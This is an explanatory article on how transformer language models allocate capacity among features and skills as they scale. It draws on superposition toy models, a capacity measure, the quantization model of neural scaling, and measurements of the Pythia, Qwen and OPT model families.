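# How language models divide their internal capacity among functions as they scale

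## What it means to divide a model's capacity, and what a shift would be

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its designers fix its size before training by choosing the number of layers and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Everything the model can do has to fit within that size. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France, reciting a software licence word for word, making a verb agree with its subject and copying a name from earlier in the prompt all use the same parameters and internal dimensions. Training divides this capacity among the tasks as a side effect of reducing prediction error.

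Capacity is a model's limited internal resource, and the question here is how its division among jobs changes as models grow. Better performance doesn't show whether the division has changed, because a model with a hundred times the parameters could improve at every job while keeping the proportions the same or changing them completely.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of *m* numbers, and *m* is the model's width. The initial vector comes from a lookup table, the embedding, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

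$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $f_\ell$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block). Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of the attention and MLP outputs so far, and researchers can examine each output separately.

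An attention head moves information between tokens. It scores the current token and every earlier one for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to add a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. Each layer has several heads in parallel. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to width *m*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

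Most of the parameters are in the matrices that do this multiplying. In a common design, each layer has about 4*m*² parameters in its attention matrices and 8*m*² in its MLP matrices, so a model with *L* layers has roughly 12*Lm*² parameters outside its embedding. Doubling the width *m* quadruples this number.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its vector space. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", whose features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

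A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. In the best-known example, the induction circuit, two attention heads continue a repeated sequence. When the text reads "Mr D" after "Dursley" has appeared once, one head has already recorded which token followed the first "D", and the other uses that record to predict the same token again.

Many neurons respond to more than one feature. As an illustration, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a single neuron that might activate for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed this happening in very small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al.,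 2026) works through the smallest possible case, with two features and one dimension. One feature raises a single number by one and the other lowers it by one. A decoder that interprets a positive number as one feature and a negative number as the other fails only when both occur together, because they cancel. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000. Such errors are a form of interference, which results from sharing a dimension and is infrequent when the features are rare but too frequent when they are common.

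Superposition in full-sized language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that a neuron can represent several features even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding such neurons does not prove that a model has too few.

Researchers separate overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a vector of width 4,096, a dictionary eight times as large has 32,768 candidate features, of which a few dozen might be active on any one token. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, and the number of features they find partly depends on that choice, which makes it hard to count the features in the model itself.

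Ablation tests whether a component matters by removing or neutralising it and seeing what the model then does worse. For instance, one could replace an induction head's output with its average over many prompts and check whether the model still completes "Dursley". The choice of replacement can affect the result. Setting an output to zero may put the model in a state it never met in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar state. Averages can have the same problem. If a component's outputs all lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which the component never outputs. Rai and colleagues describe a third option, resampling, which substitutes the component's real output on a different prompt.

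### Scaling laws and model families

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as the model and its training data grow. In the most popular form,

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that increasing *N* or *D* cannot reduce, the middle term is the error due to limited size, and the last term is the error due to limited data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted this formula after training more than 400 models, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as the computing budget increases. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil et al., 2024) found errors in the fit and re-estimated it, with *A* at about 482 and α at about 0.35. With these estimates, the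 middle term falls from about 0.36 at one billion parameters to about 0.16 at ten billion.

Extrapolating such curves is risky. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative curves that fit at least as well as the standard one. At 300 times the largest training compute, those curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

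A more basic limit is that loss can't show how a model divides its capacity. It is an average over every kind of prediction, so a smooth decline is compatible with many different internal arrangements. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) makes the related point that similar learning curves can come from too little data, too restricted a representation or unfinished training. Finding out how capacity is divided therefore requires looking inside models of several sizes.

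That requires a model family, which Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, defines as a set of models that developers train with a consistent recipe across several sizes. Three families come up repeatedly in this research:

- Pythia was built for exactly this kind of comparison. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, and released 154 snapshots of each model from along the way.
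- OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code as well as the models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.
- Qwen comes from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers six dense models (ones that use all their parameters on every token), from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

A small model from one family and a large model from another differ in much more than size. Pythia and OLMo, for example, were trained on different text, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) notes that they rescale their vectors at different points in each layer.

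### Three ways to count capacity

The most direct way to measure capacity is to count parameters, or components such as heads and neurons. This suits ablation studies, which test how many of them a task needs.

Researchers who study features usually count dimensions instead. The width is then the limit, and they measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) assigns every feature a fraction between zero and one, and these fractions cannot add up to more than the width.

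A separate measure, stored bits, is the amount of information that a model demonstrably holds about its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum for GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.78 for another small transformer family, so the number depends on the set-up.

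There is no reason for these counts to agree, and within Pythia they visibly don't:

| Pythia model | Width | Attention heads, all layers | Parameters outside the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 48 | 18.9 million |
| 410M | 1,024 | 384 | 302 million |
| 1.0B | 2,048 | 128 | 806 million |
| 12B | 5,120 | 1,440 | 11.3 billion |

From the smallest model to the largest, width grows 10-fold, heads 30-fold and parameters about 600-fold. The parameter figure follows from the 12*Lm*² rule, since the number of layers grows sixfold and *m*² a hundredfold. Between the 410M and 1.0B models, the number of heads falls by two thirds while the parameters more than double, because the designers chose fewer layers and larger heads. Qwen3 also scales unevenly. Its 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same number of heads. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) gives widths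 of 1,024 for the 0.6B model and 5,120 for the 14B model, so width grows fivefold while parameters grow about 23-fold.

A model's width doesn't determine its capacity in bits either. With unlimited numerical precision, a single dimension could in principle distinguish any number of messages, so a limit in bits requires an assumption about precision or noise. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have called capacity, each limiting something different. A claim that larger models "devote more capacity" to something is therefore incomplete without a unit.

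### Amount and share

A claim that a function gets more capacity in a larger model is incomplete if "more" could mean either an amount or a share. Suppose a function uses 100 of a small model's 200 units and 300 of a large model's 1,000. The amount has tripled, but the share has dropped from 50% to 30%. It would be correct to report either that the function grows with scale, based on the number of units, or that it shrinks, based on its share of the total.

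The Pythia models show a real shift that can be read directly from their parameter counts. Their lookup tables, which turn tokens into vectors and final vectors back into predictions, have one row of length *m* per vocabulary entry, so they grow in proportion to the width, about tenfold from the 70M model to the 12B model. Over the same range, the tables' share of all parameters falls from nearly three quarters to around a twentieth.

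A shift in how a model divides its capacity is a change in the share each function gets. Most published measurements are of amounts, such as bits stored, sequences memorized, or heads found. Converting an amount to a share means dividing it by a total, and the choice of total can reverse the answer. Suppose a function used 10 heads and 50 dimensions in the smallest Pythia model, and 100 heads and 1,000 dimensions in the largest. Its share of heads would fall from 21% to 7%, while its share of the width would double from 10% to 20%. Shares of components also need not add up to 100%, since one head can serve several tasks and an ablation study of each task will count it again.

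### What the evidence has to decide between

*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that scores for recalling facts from memory rose about twice as steeply with the logarithm of size as scores for linguistic competence. This fits the common expectation that larger models memorize more, but a steeper rise in test scores does not imply that a growing share of the parameters is devoted to recalling facts.

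The opposite expectation is that larger models abstract more, using their extra capacity for structure they can reuse across many examples, languages or phrasings. This view could draw some support from the idea that separately trained models converge on similar internal representations, to a degree that depends partly on size. Barez and colleagues consider the evidence for the strong version of the convergence idea fragile. Even solid evidence would be ambiguous, because two models that had memorized the same facts might also have similar representations.

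Memorization and generalization may also both grow, in a mix that depends on the data. Morris and colleagues trained models on datasets of increasing size and found that models memorize until their capacity is full, then begin to generalize and hold less about particular examples. If that carries over to ordinary training, the mix depends on the amount of data relative to capacity. Enlarging a model but not its dataset would favour memorization, while enlarging both together might leave the mix unchanged.

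Researchers can use theory to work out which division of capacity would minimise error under stated assumptions about the data, and so predict and explain shifts. But theory cannot show that training finds that division, or that real text meets the assumptions. Controlled training experiments can show cause and effect, because the experimenter varies model size, holds the data fixed and knows exactly what there was to learn. However, the models are usually small and the data often artificial.

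Studying families of trained models provides evidence about real language models, but developers may have varied other things along with size. Qwen's team trained its smaller released models partly on the outputs of its larger ones, so those models differ in training as well as in size. Pythia was designed carefully, but every model in the family saw about 300 billion tokens, which is more than 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and about 25 for the largest. If the mix of memorization and abstraction depends on data per parameter, those two models could differ in that mix even if size itself had no effect.

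## How a model of fixed size should divide its room among features

When there are more useful features than dimensions, a model has to leave some features out or let some overlap. Theorists can work out which choice gives the lowest error once they specify how often each feature occurs and how much it matters. The clearest results come from networks small enough to solve with algebra.

### A network that compresses features

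The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* compresses a list of feature values and then tries to recover it. Each input *x* has *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with value zero, with probability *S* (its sparsity), and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* turns these *n* numbers into a shorter vector of width *m*, and the same matrix, transposed, expands the vector again:

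$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature *i*. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the experimenter chooses $I_i$, the importance of feature *i*.

A network with two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance stored more of the features as they became sparser. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposed pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

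The loss on an input with a single active feature explains the difference. If feature *i* has the value 1 and the rest are zero, the loss is $I_i(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(|W_i|^2 + b_i))^2$ plus, for every other feature *j*, $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. Representing the feature reduces the first part. The second part is interference, and the ReLU removes it whenever the overlap $W_j \cdot W_i$ is negative. Features with opposed directions therefore do not interfere until both are active together. A slightly negative offset also removes small positive overlaps, but it weakens the active feature's own output too.

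Two features and one dimension are enough to show how importance and sparsity interact. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second a lower importance *I*, and let each be present with probability *p*. A network that gives the dimension to the first feature can only guess the second one's average, and its expected loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If it stores the two in opposite directions, $W = [1, -1]$, each recovered value is off by the smaller of the two whenever both are present, for an expected loss of $p^2(1+I)/6$. Comparing the two losses, sharing is better when

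$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

Two equally important features should share a single dimension if each is present on less than 57% of inputs. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold drops to 16%. The best weights are quite different on either side of the threshold, so a small change in the data can change the representation a lot.

The experimenters found similarly abrupt boundaries when they trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity. Shi and colleagues mention another outcome, which Tom McGrath calculated for a version without offsets. When both features are important and usually present, their directions can align, so the network stores roughly their sum.

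### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Between a whole dimension and nothing there is a range of partial arrangements, and comparing them requires a measure. Suppose someone reads feature *i* by projecting the compressed vector onto that feature's direction:

$$W_i \cdot h = \sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j$$

The result mixes the wanted feature with interference from the others. If the features are independent and equally variable, each one contributes variance in proportion to $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$. The fraction of the variance that comes from feature *i* itself is

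$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines this as the feature's capacity. This capacity is 1 when the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 by convention when the network drops the feature.

These fractions cannot add up to more than the width *m*. Let $G = W^{T}W$, so that $C_i = G_{ii}^2/(G^2)_{ii}$, and let *P* be the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the rows of *W*. Since $PG = G$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $G_{ii}^2 \le P_{ii}\,(G^2)_{ii}$, and therefore $C_i \le P_{ii}$. The diagonal entries of *P* add up to the rank of *W*, which is at most *m*.

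When two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, each has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with the other. Squaring these overlaps gives each feature a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so together they use the whole dimension.

Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72° apart. Each has two neighbours at 72°, with a squared overlap of about 0.095, and two at 144°, with a squared overlap of about 0.655. The denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 2/5, and the five together use up both dimensions.

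Capacity describes the geometry of features, not whether they can be recovered. Two features stored in the same direction, $W = [1, 1]$, also have a capacity of 1/2 each, although no decoder could determine which was present.

The bound also doesn't limit how many features a layer can hold, because the fractions can be very small. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) instead counts recoverable features, assuming that only a fixed, small number are active at once. In wide layers, doubling the width roughly squares this count, because its logarithm grows in proportion to the width. In the trained toy networks, when all features were equally important and equally sparse, the number of features learned grew only in proportion to the width. Each feature in those networks had a fixed chance of being present, so storing more features meant that more were active at once.

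### The rule for dividing the width

Suppose that extra capacity for a feature never increases the loss, and that some matrix can achieve any division within the limits. The best division then uses the whole width, and satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \lambda \quad \text{for every feature with } 0 < C_i < 1$$

The marginal loss reduction for feature *i* is the improvement from giving it slightly more capacity. This must equal the same value, λ, for every feature with partial capacity. Otherwise, moving a hundredth of a dimension from a feature that benefits less to one that benefits more would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still at least λ when $C_i = 1$, and gets nothing if its benefit is below λ even when $C_i = 0$.

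Features share dimensions only if giving a feature more capacity brings diminishing returns. When returns increase, the second half of a dimension helps a feature more than the first half, so it is better to give one feature a whole dimension than to give two features half each. Returns tend to diminish for sparse features and increase for dense ones.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* solves one example completely. The network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, with weights $v_i$ as their importance, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The best capacities are

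$$C_i = \frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa - 3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{\kappa - 3}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

κ is the features' kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. This formula applies when κ is above 3. When κ is 3 or less, the *m* most important features get one dimension each and the rest get none.

Widening the layer lowers λ, so every feature's capacity either rises or stays at its limit. For illustration, let the feature at rank *i* have importance 1/*i*, and let κ be 21, which corresponds to features that are present on about 9% of inputs if their values are uniform. At a width of 256, about 100 features get their own dimension and another 900 get part of one. Doubling the width doubles both numbers, but individual features fare very differently:

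| Importance rank | Capacity at width 256 | Capacity at width 512 | Share of width 256 | Share of width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| 150 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| 800 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.04 | 0% | 0.01% |

As total capacity grows, the top 100 features keep all their dimensions, but their combined share of capacity falls from 39% to 20%, and the difference goes to less important features. The feature at rank 150 gains capacity, though its share of the total also falls.

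The fraction of a layer's width used by features that share dimensions also depends on how importance falls off from one feature to the next. With importance falling as 1/*i*, these features take up about 61% of the width in both layers. If importance fell exponentially, the number of features with partial capacity would stay constant, so their fraction of the width would shrink as the layer widened. We can't tell from this theory whether wider models should rely more or less on sharing without knowing how importance falls off in language.

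Some evidence suggests that training uses the available width as the rule requires. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observed that trained toy networks come close to the maximum total capacity. They proved that features then settle into separate groups and interfere only with others in the same group. However, a network can reach the maximum total without dividing it in the best way. The toy networks often got stuck in a worse arrangement because gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights) has difficulty moving from one geometry to another.

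### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, divide up parameters instead of dimensions. They propose that what a model knows consists of discrete units, or quanta, each of which might retrieve a fact or carry out a small algorithm. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Well-trained models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

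$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha + 1)}$$

where $p_k$ is the fraction of predictions that use the quantum of rank *k*. If each quantum improves the predictions that use it by the same amount, a model with the first *K* quanta still has errors wherever it needs one of the others:

$$L_K - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k > K} p_k \propto K^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose finally that every quantum needs the same number of parameters, *c*. A model with *N* parameters then has room for *N*/*c* quanta, and its loss above the floor $L_\infty$ falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, the same form as the size term in the scaling laws. A smooth loss curve can therefore result from many abrupt gains, each too small to notice in the average.

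Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data they built to have this structure. They made 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies (α = 0.4). In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly at some network size, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that language has the required structure.

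They measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. If the theory holds, that exponent is α. Multiplying the parameters by ten would then give the model ten times as many quanta but reduce the loss above its floor by only 17%, because the added quanta are rarely useful.

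The loss on individual tokens was harder to reconcile with sudden learning. It dropped at a single model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens uses several quanta, acquired at different sizes. This is hard to test because a long enough list of small quanta can fit any gradual curve. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise, because they trained only one model at each size.

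Michaud and colleagues' most direct search for quanta used gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how each parameter would have to change to improve that prediction, so two predictions that rely on the same parameters should have similar gradients. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense. In one, for instance, every token continued a sequence of numbers, though the number itself differed each time.

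If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies. The measured slope on a logarithmic plot was about −1.24, while the scaling exponent implied −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two are compatible, but this is a weak test. A slope of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, at which ten times the parameters would reduce the loss above the floor by 42% instead of 17%. The method also assigns each token to a single group, although most tokens in the same study seemed to depend on several quanta. Because the study applied the method only to its smallest model, the result provides no evidence that larger models keep the same quanta and add rarer ones.

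According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the exponent for parameters but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative in which a model learns skills in sequence, starting each one once the previous one is complete. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to published results, though the paper does not present the alternative as a full account of scaling.

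### What happens to shares as models grow

Both theories predict that as a model grows, the most common functions keep the capacity they have, so their share of the total falls. In the quantization model, everything a small model can do takes up a tenth of a model ten times its size, and rarer quanta fill the rest. Under the capacity rule, a feature's share can rise while the feature is still gaining fractions of a dimension, but it must fall once the feature has a full dimension.

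The two theories predict falls of very different sizes, because one measures capacity in dimensions and the other in parameters. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the share of the width taken up by a feature with its own dimension would fall tenfold, while the share of the parameters taken up by a quantum that uses a fixed number of them would fall about 600-fold. The theories also conflict if they apply to the same function, because a function that kept a whole dimension, and sole use of the weights attached to it, would need about 60 times as many parameters in the largest model as in the smallest. The smallest model has about 37,000 parameters outside the embedding for each dimension of width, and the largest has about 2.2 million.

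Neither theory directly predicts whether larger models memorize more or abstract more, because both rank features by frequency and importance. If grammatical rules are common and individual facts are rare, extra capacity should go mostly to facts, but many reusable skills are also rare. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) gives the example of finding an off-by-one error in a loop, a specialized skill that builds on much more common ones. A large model's extra capacity could go to obscure facts, to such skills, or to both, depending on how frequent and useful each is in the training text.

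Both predictions also assume that a model handles the most useful items first and leaves out the least useful. It is uncertain whether language models leave features out. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found signs that they represent nearly all features, with overlapping representations, which leads to a different scaling law.

### Assumptions that real models may break

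The formulas treat features as independent, but features in text are strongly related. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that when two features tend to occur together and there is room for only one, the network stores their combination and discards the difference between them. A wider network can separate the two, so a researcher would count two features instead of one, even though the narrower network already stored some of the information.

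Overlap between related features can even help a network recover them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. The network placed related words close together, so the presence of "December" helped it recover "Christmas". Under the capacity formula, this overlap still lowers each feature's capacity. For example, twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle have a capacity of only 1/6 each, yet two dimensions are enough to recover all twelve features perfectly if they vary together in two independent ways.

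The arrangement also changed with width. In an artificial example with twelve related features, Prieto and colleagues found that the features formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions and opposed pairs when it had six to ten. At twelve, each feature had its own dimension. In the experiment with words, the groups of related words were distinct at a width of 200 and weaker at 800, but reappeared when training penalised large weights. A wider model may therefore arrange the same features differently as well as add new ones, and the training method affects the arrangement.

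Skills depend on one another too. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the quantization model usually treats them as separate contributions that add up, and that the quanta researchers discover often do not correspond to skills a person would recognise. Minniti and colleagues address the first point by letting some quanta be prerequisites for others. For example, a network may learn to compute $x^8$ much more easily if it first learns squaring and then applies it three times. In their version, the network next learns the quantum with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, given what it has already learned.

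In toy models, the experimenter sets the importance of each feature in advance. In Minniti and colleagues' version, importance depends partly on training, because a skill's priority depends on which other skills the network has learned. They tested this with artificial tasks in which "child" tasks could build on "parent" tasks. When the child tasks appeared in the data 1.1 times as often as the parent tasks, the network learned the parent tasks first. When they appeared five times as often, it learned most of the child tasks first, apparently by direct shortcuts. The tasks were identical, so frequency alone seems to have determined whether the network built on a shared component.

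Learning in order of usefulness can also be an assumption rather than a result. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified linear networks, describes Nam and colleagues' solvable version of the quantization model. In that version, sudden learning follows from the mathematics of training, but the treatment of model size assumes that a network with room for *N* skills has access to exactly the *N* most frequent ones.

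The assumption that every quantum needs the same number of parameters is probably the easiest to relax. Minniti and colleagues let that number grow with the quantum's rank as $k^{\delta}$, which changes the exponent for parameters from α to α/(1 + δ). If δ is 1, a model with ten times the parameters has only about three times as many quanta. The original quanta still need the same number of parameters as before, so their share falls to a tenth. That prediction would change if a larger model used more parameters for a skill it already had, perhaps to perform it more accurately. The quantization model rules this out because a quantum is either present or absent, while the capacity rule allows it until the feature has a full dimension. Minniti and colleagues' scaling experiments used quanta that all needed the same number of parameters, and none of their experiments involved a language model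 trained on ordinary text.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence against purely all-or-nothing learning. It found that networks gradually developed internal features for a task before suddenly mastering it. A network can therefore use capacity for a skill before its results improve, and an estimate based only on skills the network has already mastered would miss that capacity.

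The amount of training data also limits how many quanta a model can learn. In the original theory, a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, and the number of quanta it can learn from a dataset grows only as $D^{1/(\alpha + 1)}$. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines this limit with the one set by parameters to determine how many quanta a model learns, and notes that repeating the same text does not create new rare skills. Once a model has learned every quantum it can from its data, the theory assigns no function to the remaining parameters, and so does not predict how training would use them.

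## How crowded features become as models widen

In the quantization model, a small model lacks the rarer skills. Language models may instead represent almost everything at once, in overlapping directions, and widening a model would then change how crowded those directions are. Superposition density measures this crowding as the number of represented features per dimension of width. It falls if a wider model spreads the same features over more dimensions, and rises if the number of features grows faster than the width.

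### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues studied crowding in a network that compresses features and then recovers them, like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their largest experiment used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. All features were equally important but differed in frequency, with feature *i* active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs. Each input had one active feature on average.

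To vary the overlap without changing the data, Liu and colleagues adjusted weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With enough decay, only the more frequent features keep a direction, because representing a rare feature reduces the loss too little to offset the shrinkage. They also reversed the setting, so that it pushed every feature's vector towards length one. Most lengths ended up near zero or one, which made the represented features easy to count.

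Positive decay produced weak superposition. The network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, with little overlap, and dropped the rest. If it represents the *k* most frequent features perfectly, its loss is

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>k} p_i$$

where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. The loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the features left out. Suppose the frequencies fall as a power of rank, $p_i \propto i^{-a}$ with *a* above 1, and *k* is close to the width *m*. The sum then falls as $m^{-(a-1)}$, which is the quantization model's argument with dimensions in place of parameters. If *a* is 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank instead, the loss did not follow a power law at all.

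Reversing weight decay produced strong superposition, in which every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference between features. This loss is proportional to the squared overlaps between their directions, which average about 1/*m* in a model of width *m*, so doubling the width about halves the loss. The fitted exponents for the fall in loss with width were 1.01 when feature frequencies declined exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they declined linearly. At the same width, networks in strong superposition also had a lower loss than those in weak superposition.

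The exponent stayed near 1 unless the frequencies fell very steeply. Across many runs, Liu and colleagues found that it was approximately

$$\max\{1,\; 2(a-1)\}$$

so the data start to matter when *a* exceeds 1.5. They explain this by dividing the features into two groups. The most frequent features, up to about *m*²/2 of them, have directions nearly at right angles to one another, while the rest crowd together and overlap heavily. If those heavy overlaps don't shrink as the network widens, they contribute a loss proportional to the total frequency beyond rank *m*²/2, which falls as $m^{-2(a-1)}$.

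This explanation does not produce the rule by itself. If the loss were the sum of a part that falls as 1/*m* and a part that falls as $m^{-2(a-1)}$, the part that falls more slowly would dominate in wide networks. The exponent would then be the smaller of 1 and 2(*a* − 1), whereas the rule takes the larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever arrangement makes the loss fall faster, but they have no derivation and call the rule an observation. In networks wide enough for *m*²/2 to exceed the number of features, the exponent again stayed near 1 for moderate values of *a*, but for large values it rose more slowly than the rule predicts.

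### A lower limit on overlap

The 1/*m* behaviour follows from geometry. Take ν directions of length one in *m* dimensions, with ν larger than *m*, and put all their overlaps in a ν × ν matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to ν, and at most *m* of them are above zero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least ν²/*m*. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the ν(ν − 1) remaining entries gives the smallest possible mean squared overlap. The largest overlap, ignoring its sign, must be at least the square root of that:

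$$\text{largest overlap} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{(\nu-1)\,m}}$$

With 50,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.031 or more. In 4,096 dimensions, that figure falls to about 0.015. Both overlaps are small, corresponding to angles of roughly 88° and 89°. Quadrupling the width cuts the squared bound from about 0.00096 to about 0.00022, slightly more than a factor of four, and reduces the number of directions per dimension from about 49 to about 12.

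The overlaps can all equal the bound only if there are at most *m*(*m* + 1)/2 directions, which is where the *m*²/2 in the two-group explanation comes from. Even for the narrowest Pythia model, with 512 dimensions, this limit is about 131,000, well above the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The feature's direction was the token's row in the output matrix, which turns a model's final vector into predictions. No row had a length near zero, so each model represented tens of thousands of tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. By this definition, the models are in strong superposition.

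Token frequencies fell with an exponent *a* close to 1. For such data, strong superposition predicts that the loss due to limited width falls as 1/*m*, whereas weak superposition predicts an exponent near zero. Liu and colleagues measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \text{constant}$$

with a separate constant for each combination of family and text, 18 adjustable numbers in all. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla models, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained for their scaling law, gave a similar result. Their parameters grew as the 2.52nd power of width, and their loss fell with an exponent of about 0.35 in parameters, which implies a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. If tokens are a reasonable stand-in for features, these values are hard to reconcile with weak superposition.

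The overlaps are weaker evidence. Their mean square roughly followed 1/*m*, but the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/*m*, so an untrained output matrix would show the same pattern. Linking overlap to loss requires another argument, because language models minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. Liu and colleagues expand the cross-entropy for small overlaps and find a term proportional to the squared overlap, assuming that the larger terms do not depend on width.

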